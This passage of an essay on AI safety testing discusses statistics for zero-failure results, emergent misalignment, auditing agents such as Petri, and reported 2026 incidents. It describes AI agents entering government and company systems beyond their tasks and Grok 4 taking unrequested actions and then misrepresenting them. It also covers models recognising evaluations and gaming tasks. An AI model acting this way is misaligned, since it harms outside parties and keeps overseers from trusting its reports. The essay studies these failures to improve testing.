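For emotional reliance, violations rose from 11 to 39 per 1,000 replies. OpenAI called the two models largely comparable on these tests except for self-harm, where the decline was statistically significant. It added that a live experiment showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is safer in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

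These are improvements, but the score is still a count of bad replies, so a chatbot that told the man in the new city to rest on thirty separate evenings might score 1.000. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) comes closer to grading a pattern by having a second model judge the whole transcript of a simulated conversation on 19 measures. But a simulated user can't become lonelier, so this kind of test can show only that a chatbot behaves in ways people think will cause harm.

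### The state lawsuits of 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and reports that Florida sued in June. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. They also allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) also reports an allegation that the chatbot fosters dangerous emotional dependence.

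OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It said no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

Some of the allegations are harder to test than others. A doctor can check a piece of medical advice by reading one answer. To check whether ChatGPT's agreeable manner made users dependent, a court or a tester would need to know what those users would have been like with a less agreeable chatbot, or none. Trials of agreeable and relationship-seeking chatbots give the general idea some support, since these traits changed people's feelings toward the chatbots, but the trials can't show what happened to any particular teenager.

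### What a suitable test needs

To test whether a new chatbot makes people withdraw from others, a developer could give it to a random half of several thousand volunteers and leave the rest with the old version. Both groups would use their version as they liked for two months, with its memory switched on. At the start and end, the researchers would ask everyone how lonely they were and how many people they had seen that week. If the old version might be equally harmful, the trial would also need a group that used no chatbot or used one much less.

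In this design, many turns can expose a model whose behaviour gets worse late in a conversation, and repeated sessions allow habits to form. The comparison group separates the chatbot's effect on loneliness from that of winter or exams. Measuring the person's loneliness rather than their approval of the chatbot avoids the mistake in the GPT-4o trial.

Detecting small effects requires many people. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. That is about 175 for a difference of 0.3 and 1,570 for 0.1, the size of Zhao and colleagues' main result. Measuring people's loneliness beforehand reduces the number needed. If their first score has a correlation of 0.8 with their last, the 1,570 falls by 64%, to about 565 in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find that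 many volunteers in a day.

A greater obstacle is that a model may be replaced before a trial of it ends. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May, June and August 2026, so a two-month trial that began with the May version would have outlasted it. A sensible solution is to run long trials on the effects of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and then quickly measure how much of that behaviour each new version shows. Kirk and colleagues did something similar when they ran a trial and also scored 100 models for relationship-seeking behaviour. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on a scale where users' attachment peaked near 0.5. Applying the trial's results to other models assumes that models with the same score affect people in the same way, but the trial used only one model.

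Even a good trial will probably miss rare, severe harm. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached, a trial of 3,000 people will include four or five of them. Developers would also need to look for such users in real conversations, with privacy safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available models satisfactorily detected 12 of 14 behaviours linked to overreliance, though some of those behaviours appeared in too few users to be confident that the result would hold elsewhere.

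### Whether a longer list is enough

Those who favour clearly stated harms can reasonably reply that once somebody notices a chatbot flattering people or encouraging them to withdraw, testers can add that harm to the list. OpenAI added sycophancy after April 2025 and emotional reliance that October. On this view, the GPT-4o update is a reason to lengthen the list and add a few slower tests.

That argument is mostly right, but listing a harm helps only if the test can detect it. OpenAI now lists emotional reliance but scores each reply separately, which misses reliance that develops even if every reply is acceptable.

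This reply also assumes that somebody noticed the harm first. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend because it was blatant and millions of them were using the model. A slight loss of human company is much harder to notice. People don't complain that they asked ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking their mother, and they may not connect a lonelier year with the chatbot. ChatGPT had been available for about three and a half years when Zhao and colleagues began their trial.

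Expert testers came closest to noticing the GPT-4o problem before release, but they had no name for it and no score to weigh against the user trial. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on such qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. That rule might have stopped the April update. It will also delay some harmless updates, because a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off will often turn out to mean nothing. OpenAI hasn't said how strong that feeling has to be to block a launch.

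## Unexpected failures and what a clean test says about them

Testers can't list a failure that nobody has noticed or thought of. Betley and colleagues (2025) found one such failure, now known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (further trained) well-behaved language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

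### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, according to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, but neither made the models misbehave on other subjects. These controls rule out the simplest explanations, that any extra training on code causes the misbehavior or that any flawed code does. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples gives flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

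Other narrow subjects can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the share only to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

One leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters from the text they first train on, and that training on bad behaviour strengthens the nasty ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that makes the model misbehave when researchers strengthen it. Quotations from morally questionable characters activate this pattern most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona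 Features*, found similar patterns in four openly available models. They made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned by strengthening a single pattern, and they could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

That is good evidence that these patterns are responsible for the effect. It is less clear why training on bad code strengthens a whole character instead of teaching only bad code, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the question as open.

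The size of the effect is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work that found the effect across model families, sizes and training methods. The effect is probably real and widespread, but a figure such as 40.7% comes from one model and one dataset.

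Red teams routinely tested for harmful answers well before 2025, but they had no reason to check for them after training a model on programming. A company that reran all its safety tests after every round of training could have caught the problem, but rerunning only the coding tests would have missed it. Tests that measure only refusals might also miss it, because a model can start volunteering harmful answers without becoming more willing to grant harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore proposes measuring how much eight kinds of misbehaviour change between the original model and the fine-tuned one, with a harmless fine-tune for comparison.

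### The agent incidents of 2026

An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal without permission on June 18, 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the agent gained access to files that weren't public. According to OpenAI, these contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

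OpenAI didn't know about this for about two months. It discovered the incident in August while reviewing cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly during training and evaluation, and told the Australian government on September 10, according to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI blamed poor monitoring and alarms for failing to notice that break-in at the time, and said it had since improved both. By late September it had disclosed nine incidents of misalignment, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026). By mid-October the total was 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

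Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

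The companies had already recognised parts of this as risks. OpenAI had been tracking its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since its first safety framework in 2023. Misbehaviour by a company's own agents was also a known risk. METR, an independent evaluation group, had assessed it with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But OpenAI's framework has no risk category specifically for an agent on an ordinary research task entering a stranger's computer system because that helps with the task. Tests of hacking skill and of refusals don't show what an agent does when nobody has mentioned hacking.

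Unexpected failures can also be common. The British institute saw unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs while testing something else. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is, which suggests the institute had not thought this outcome likely.

### What zero failures show

If a team tests for a failure on its list 3,000 times and never sees it, the failure could still be happening about once in every thousand uses.

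If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, so a clean run becomes harder to explain as luck. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate that would give a clean run only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value of *p* very close to 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

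The statistician Hanley published the rule in a 1983 paper on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon. A surgeon whose first 30 operations with a new technique had no complications can rule out a complication rate above about 10%, so the next patient could still face a risk of nearly 10%.

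The bound matters more for a chatbot than for a surgeon because a chatbot has so many users. The table applies the bound to a product with ten million uses a day, assuming they all resemble the test cases.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
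| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The last column is an upper bound, and the real number could be zero. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test. Suppose the previous version failed once in every 10,000 uses, which is 1,000 failures a day. If the new version were just as bad, 3,000 trials would still produce no failures 74% of the time. A clean result would therefore give the team hardly any reason to think the new version was better.

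A team that starts with no such knowledge can turn the result into a best guess, but the guess depends on how the team represents its ignorance. Treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand gives an expected rate of 1 in 3,002, or about 3,300 failures a day. Another standard choice gives more weight to rates near the two ends and halves that estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and they recommend using whatever the team does know.

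### What the bound leaves out

The 3,000 trials are much weaker evidence if they aren't independent. A team might write 30 prompts and run each one 100 times. If the failure depends mostly on the prompt, the team has in effect tested only 30 situations, and the upper bound is nearer to 10% than to 0.1%. An imperfect judge also weakens the result. A judge that recognises only 80% of failures raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.125%, and if the judge can't recognise the failure at all, the bound is meaningless.

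The bound also covers only the failure the judge was looking for. The team that checked translated medicine leaflets for awkward English and missing warnings could have read 3,000 of them and found neither problem. At the other team's rate of six wrong doses per 1,000 leaflets, about 18 of those 3,000 would still have told patients to take the wrong amount.

A clean result also applies only to the conditions tested. Three thousand clean trials in a chat window aren't evidence about the same model with a web browser and a company credit card. More trials can't fix the problem if the model behaves better whenever it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report, acknowledging that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

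Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how a search can miss conditions nobody realised were relevant. In July 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set in which the model had had internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, partly for speed. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake.

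Anthropic then searched a much wider set of about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The second search found the four known incidents again, which is useful evidence that it worked. But four is a small number, and a search that catches each incident only 47% of the time would still find all four in 5% of attempts. The known incidents probably shaped what staff told Claude to look for, so an unfamiliar kind of incident would be harder to catch. A filter for internet access will also miss misbehaviour that doesn't involve the internet. Even so, the wider search makes it much less likely that many more break-ins of this kind remain in Anthropic's records.

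### Estimating how much is still unseen

The rule of three applies to a single named failure. A team that records different failures can also estimate how much it hasn't seen yet, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed.

Suppose a team has recorded 60 failures of a chatbot and sorted them into 25 kinds, 12 of which it has seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of failures, which is 12/60, or 20%.

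If any one of the 60 failures had come last, it would have been a surprise unless another of the 59 was of the same kind. Twelve failures, or a fifth, were the only one of their kind, so the next failure has about a one-in-five chance of being a new kind. The team has probably seen most of what ordinary use will produce if most kinds on the record have turned up many times, but only a small part of it if nearly every kind has turned up once.

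The 20% is a share of failures, not of uses. If the 60 failures came from 20,000 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is 12 in 20,000, or 0.06%. Ten million similar conversations a day would then produce about 6,000 failures of kinds the team has not recorded.

Software testers already use the method. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Just as ecologists estimate how many species in a forest they have yet to see, *STADS* estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a behaviour that no earlier input did. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets this as residual risk, the probability that an attacker with no better tools or resources than the tester will find a weakness the tester missed. It also suggests that certifiers set a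 maximum residual risk for each level of assurance, so that everyone knows in advance how much testing is enough.

A chatbot team could apply this estimate fairly directly by having a program generate prompts in a fixed way, or by reading a random sample of real conversations. The estimate requires every failure to be an independent draw from the same unchanging mixture, but the team doesn't need to know how common each kind of failure is.

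Red teaming violates that assumption. A tester who gets a chatbot to insult someone will naturally try ten variations, so the record contains many examples of one kind of failure and the share of kinds seen once falls. Some of the crowdsourced testers in Feffer and colleagues' case studies did much the same. An estimate from that record would make the team look closer to finished than it was. Paying testers only for new discoveries would have the opposite effect, because they would report each kind once and the formula would give 100% however thoroughly they had searched.

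The mixture also changes when the developer updates the model or people start using it for something new, so a record from March may be a poor guide to October.

Even with a proper random sample, the estimate depends on how the team sorts its failures. If the team merges narrow kinds into broader ones until only four kinds have been seen exactly once, the estimate drops from 20% to about 7%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. So the team should write its sorting rules before it counts the failures. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and the next new kind of failure could be a spelling mistake or a break-in.

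### What METR thought Anthropic's evidence could rule out

Developers of the most capable models have the harder task of arguing from failures they have looked for to failures they may not know about. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic attempts this and claims, among other things, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models the report covers. It supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of how they behave. It rates each of the four as showing that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

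Whether four moderate arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each has a 30% chance, an invented figure, of being wrong about a badly misaligned model. If their errors are unrelated, all four will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if every error comes from the model recognising when somebody is checking, all four will be wrong together 30% of the time, and the other three arguments add nothing to the first. Anthropic's four arguments probably fall between these cases, because its training review relies less directly on the model's behaviour in a test than the assessment does.

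In October, METR published its review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

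That last doubt is the most damaging, because a method that would indicate low risk whether or not the risk was low provides no evidence of low risk, however many transcripts it covers. METR's doubt is milder, but it still means that readers should give Anthropic's clean results less weight than their number suggests. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

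METR's reliance on limited capability makes sense for unknown failures. A test of behaviour covers only the situations that somebody thought to create, but a model that can't do something can't do it for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of. However, this evidence has to be gathered again for each more capable model, and it depends on the model not hiding what it can do. Anthropic addresses hidden capabilities in a separate claim, and it concedes that both capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

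Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusion changed. METR had reached a similar verdict earlier in the year, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a different conclusion, that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research.

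In both cases, METR considered whether a conclusion was true separately from whether the evidence established it. A company could easily obscure this distinction by quoting only METR's best guess, as could a critic by quoting only "far from adequate".

### Whether unknown failures justify unlimited testing

Anyone who wants to delay a product can say that it might fail in a way nobody has thought of. No test result can refute this. Even three million clean trials leave the upper bound on the failure rate above zero, and cutting that bound to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. If the mere possibility of an unknown failure were a reason for more testing, it would be just as good a reason after every test.

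Part of the trouble comes from treating upper bounds as estimates. Suppose a team has seen one fault 15 times in 3,000 trials, a rate of 0.5%, and has looked for a second, equally serious fault 300 times without finding it. The upper bound for the second fault is 1%, so a team that ranks faults by their upper bounds will work first on the one it has never seen. A failure that nobody has tested for has an upper bound of 100%, so it will rank above all the others. Winkler and colleagues argue more generally that deliberately cautious numbers can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and that it is better to be candid than conservative. A candid estimate for an untested failure would draw on how similar products have behaved, and would usually be far below 100%.

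However, the objection doesn't justify testing only what is on the list, because a little broad testing can find a great deal. If 40.7% of a model's answers to general questions are misaligned, six such questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one bad answer. If an agent goes out of bounds in 21% of runs, reading 13 runs gives about the same chance of finding a case. These calculations assume that somebody asks similar questions or reads the runs with an open mind, but nobody has to know in advance what the failure will be. The first few hours of such work are probably among the most productive in any evaluation.

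A team will find fewer new failures in the next few hundred hours, and it can agree beforehand when to stop. For example, it might read random conversations until the estimated chance that the next one contains a new kind of failure falls below 0.01%, and start again after each major update. Where conversations aren't sampled at random, as in red teaming, the team could set a fixed budget instead. Either rule would answer the complaint that the search never ends, although the threshold is still a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

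No such stopping rule works for a failure that is very rare and catastrophic. To lower the upper bound to one in a billion, a team would need three billion clean trials, all resembling circumstances that may never have arisen. Past some point it makes more sense to limit the damage an unknown failure could do. An agent without internet access can't enter a government portal, regardless of why it might try. But many useful agents need the internet, and for those a developer has to rely more on narrow permissions and on alarms that go off within minutes. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in August, about two months after it happened.

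## Testing without a named target

In open-ended testing, a team has no particular problem in mind, but it still has to choose what inputs to give the system, who will read the results, and how to tell a real failure from an answer that is merely odd. Experts, other AI models, or the people who use the product can look for failures.

### Experts without a list

*What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes how Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 after learning of it in October 2022. Microsoft gave the model to more than 20 of its own specialists, in fields that included law, policy, engineering and security. They worked on the raw model, before Microsoft had added any safeguards, and tried to find as many risks and kinds of failure as they could. They also gave a few national-security experts access and interviewed them. This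 work produced a list of risk areas to investigate further, which let Microsoft start on safeguards early.

Targeted testing came later, as Microsoft built GPT-4 into Bing Chat. More than 50 specialists tested the application with its safeguards in place, focusing each week on particular features and risks. They had the list of risks from the first round but still found new ones, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them. So it is worth looking for new risks even when a list exists, especially when the model has just become part of a new product. Microsoft doesn't name the new risks, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious they were.

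OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 was less open-ended. It recruited 41 outside experts, but chose them to match the areas it expected to be riskiest, including specialists in chemistry, law and healthcare. An expert testing chemistry might notice that the model gives bad legal advice, but a developer can't rely on that.

A finding from this kind of testing starts as one saved conversation. To confirm it, a colleague can repeat the conversation several times, and someone who knows the subject can judge whether the answer would do harm.

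*Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in a one-day workshop in 2023 thought red teaming was useful for assessing known risks but limited for unknown or chronic ones. One workshop is weak evidence, but the point about chronic risks is hard to dispute, since an afternoon of conversation with a model can't show how a term of homework help affects a pupil. The participants were perhaps too pessimistic about finding unknown risks, at least when testers, like Microsoft's, don't have to work through a list.

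### Rewarding variety

People also run out of ideas, and a program can try far more questions than they can. Google DeepMind used this approach to test a chatbot based on its Gopher model. One language model wrote opening questions, the chatbot answered them, and a scoring model picked out the offensive answers. The researchers then trained the first model on the questions that had led to offensive answers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the project generated about 500,000 questions, which were at least as effective as human-written ones at drawing out offensive replies.

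A program that is rewarded only for success will tend to find one question that works and reword it thousands of times. Testers can prevent this by rewarding variety too. One simple rule scores each question as *h* × (1 − *s*), where *h* is how harmful the answer is and *s* is the question's similarity to the closest earlier success. A reworded old question that gets a very harmful answer (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0.95) scores 0.045, while a new question that gets a moderately harmful answer (*h* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2) scores 0.4, so the program is rewarded more for the new question. DeepMind's researchers made their questions more effective while keeping them diverse.

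This varies the questions but doesn't necessarily vary the kinds of failure found. A scoring model that detects offensive language will pass a polite answer that gives the wrong drug dose. The DeepMind team also looked for leaked data, contact details and bias against groups, but somebody had named each of these problems beforehand.

### Agents that invent the test

Auditing agents go further by inventing whole situations. The best-known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction". A hypothetical one would put the tested model in charge of a charity's accounts and let it discover that the treasurer has been paying himself. An AI model called the auditor then plays the charity's manager, writes the emails and makes up the results whenever the tested model uses a tool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment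 Scaffolds* (2026) describes a set-up in which this continues for up to 30 auditor turns. Normally the auditor can also go back and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested every model on 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. Because xAI's Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, researchers read its transcripts and found a pattern that the score alone could not reveal. The model often did things nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

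Models can often tell that such a scenario is artificial. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together these changes made Claude models show awareness of being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47.3%. They also surrounded the opportunities for misbehaviour with more mundane material, and some models seem to have missed those opportunities. A model may therefore score better after changes like these only because it didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

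Using material from real deployments can make audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases. This raised their score for how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models gamed their tasks. According to Anthropic, the third version of Petri, now managed by the nonprofit Meridian Labs, has an add-on called Dish that can run a test inside the same software as the real product.

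The newest approach starts from a real session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took the opening of a real coding agent's transcript and had the auditor continue it towards a chosen behaviour. They were studying overeagerness, in which an agent goes beyond what its user asked for, as OpenAI's agent did when it entered the Australian Medicare portal. Across 900 audits, models voiced suspicion of a test no more often than in the real sessions. Each of the three models was worst at something different:

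- DeepSeek V4 Pro at misusing a colleague's credentials
- GPT-5.6 Terra at bypassing file permissions
- Kimi K3 at treating a question about a problem as an instruction to fix it

This is useful for outsiders, who can't monitor a company's private traffic. But Lim and Neo chose all three behaviours before they began, so their test, though realistic, was less suited to finding others.

### How often auditors and judges go wrong

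Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so it is hard to say what share of them an auditing agent finds. *AuditBench* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. An investigating agent talks to each model, uses its available tools, and then guesses the hidden behaviour. The agent did best with tools that only question the model from outside, but success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Some tools also pointed to the right answer, but the agent did not use that evidence well. These results probably overstate the method's effectiveness in one respect, because researchers could plant only behaviours they had thought of.

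Judge models also make mistakes. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) compared several of them with GPT-5. Of the failures that GPT-5 rated severe, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or as no failure at all. The two largest local judges did this for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it judged the cases again. Because the comparison uses GPT-5's ratings rather than the true severity, these figures exclude any failures that GPT-5 missed.

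The same study gives a rough idea of how often false alarms occur. The team ran its auditing tool on ordinary models and on copies altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests. With the strongest local auditor and judge, only one of the 30 runs on ordinary models scored low enough to overlap with the runs on the altered copies. That is reassuring, but the altered copies differed greatly from the ordinary models, and a subtle problem would be harder to distinguish from no problem at all.

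When problems are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than real ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and a judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 209 transcripts, of which only about 4% contain a real problem. People can read 209 transcripts in a few days, which is much better than reading 10,000, but a team that reported the number of flags as its result would overstate the number of problems about twentyfold.

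### The judge's own list

A more basic limit of automated audits is that a judge needs criteria for what to look for. Gautam and colleagues count 38 dimensions that Petri's default judge scores, including deception of users and unprompted initiative. If the tested model dropped a decimal comma while translating a medicine leaflet, none of the dimensions named so far would obviously apply, and the transcript could receive an excellent score.

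The seeds are a list too. Anthropic advises people who write them to brainstorm widely, include situations that aren't yet plausible, and borrow from real incidents. The resulting list is much longer and stranger than the ones most red teams have. The auditor also improvises, so a scenario about accounts may turn up a problem unrelated to money. But if the judge isn't asked about that problem and nobody reads the transcript, it goes unnoticed.

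A team can reduce the problem by asking the judge to describe whatever is most unusual in a transcript before scoring anything, and by having people read some of the transcripts the judge passed. If 5% of the passed transcripts contain a problem the judge can't recognise, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random choice also matters because the Good-Turing estimate of how much a team has yet to see doesn't work on transcripts a judge has selected. Human readers can still miss problems too, as a person who doesn't read German would with the missing comma.

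### Real conversations and outside reports

Developers can also look for surprises in how people use a product. One way is to have a model summarise each conversation without names or personal details, and a program group similar summaries. Another model gives each group a title, and an analyst looks through the titles for anything unexpected. To confirm a finding, the analyst reads a sample from the group, with suitable protection for users' privacy.

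Suppose the school district groups 40,000 conversations with its tutoring chatbot and finds 900 about arguments with parents, mostly late in the evening. Nobody had tested the chatbot for that, because it was meant for algebra. The district hasn't found any harm yet, but it now knows about a use it should test. Grouping conversations in a similar way might have helped OpenAI in early 2025, when it was slow to realise how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

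This method's main advantage over a judge is that it needs no list of harms, but it is better at finding uses than failures. A summary such as "user asks for a leaflet in English" leaves out the dose, and ten dangerous conversations can easily go unnoticed in a group of 5,000 harmless ones.

Outsiders find some of the failures that developers miss, as the pharmacist did with the medicine leaflets. A useful report gives the developer's staff enough detail to reproduce the failure. They can then judge how serious it is, fix it if possible, and add it to their tests. Some companies pay for reports through "bug bounties". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, and it lists bounties among OpenAI's ways of looking for unknown weaknesses. A bounty that pays only for certain kinds of flaw will mostly attract reports of those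 kinds. People can also report only what they notice, so a developer is far more likely to hear about a wrong dose than about a user who became slightly lonelier over a year.

### Testing a theory of training

Some hazards may not appear in any of these tests. A model might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, or dangerous behaviour might emerge only after the model gains capabilities it doesn't yet have. One proposal for such hazards is to test a theory of how training shapes behaviour. Researchers state the theory precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, then try to disprove it on systems they can study safely. If it survives repeated attempts, they have some reason to trust its predictions about a system whose bad behaviour they can't demonstrate directly.

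One such theory is that advanced models trained mainly on outcomes will pretend to be obedient and disobey when they think they can get away with it. Researchers could train weaker models this way and see whether they behave deceptively. If they do, a stronger model's good behaviour in tests becomes less reassuring, because the theory predicts that it would behave well there. The developer would also know what to change in the stronger model's training.

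A more ordinary example is the theory that rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings from users leads it to flatter them. To test it, researchers could train four copies of a small model, with ratings making up 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the reward, and predict that flattery will rise at each step. If it doesn't, the theory is wrong or at least incomplete. If it does, the developer has a warning that future updates that rely on ratings may increase flattery, including kinds that nobody has written a test for.

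The research on emergent misalignment already includes a test of this sort, since its educational examples ruled out the theory that any flawed code makes a model misbehave generally. With this approach, one theory can cover many failures, including some in situations that don't exist yet. But somebody has to think of the theory, and one that holds for small models may not hold for large ones. Passing a test is also weak evidence for a theory that was too vague to fail. For example, "pretends to be obedient" would need a definition that two research teams could apply to the same transcripts and mostly agree about. Developers are in the best position to do this work because outsiders often don't know how a company trained its model.

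### What companies have promised

The companies' safety frameworks contain very little about open-ended testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports how the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 of them in December 2025 on 65 criteria, from 0% for something a framework doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. For identifying unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, Amazon got 10%, G42 and NVIDIA got 7%, and the other nine companies got 0%.

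To do well, a company had to commit to a process before release that was dedicated to finding unknown risks, whether its own staff or outsiders carried it out. It also had to explain why the testers had enough time, resources, access and expertise. Amazon and G42 got their few points for signalling that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA for saying it might test for "emerging risks". (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.)

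The table shows these marks alongside two other assessments of the five best-known companies in the group, both by the Future of Life Institute. *Risk Identification* gave marks in July 2025. A year later, the institute described what each framework contained, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, but gave no percentage for this item.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Approach to unknown risks in mid-2026 |
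|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | Literature reviews, expert advice, research, monitoring and incident investigations, but no specified search before release |
| OpenAI | 3% | 0% | Adversarial testing, red teaming and bug bounties |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | A promise to keep assessing whether there are other areas of risk |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | Advance threat modelling to see whether new capabilities bring new risks |
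| xAI | 0% | 0% | No process specifically for unknown risks |

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, so its fall from 3% to 0% probably reflects a difference in marking rather than a change by the company. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and its plans are the most specific of the five. They include workshops where experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes, followed by new tests for any they find.

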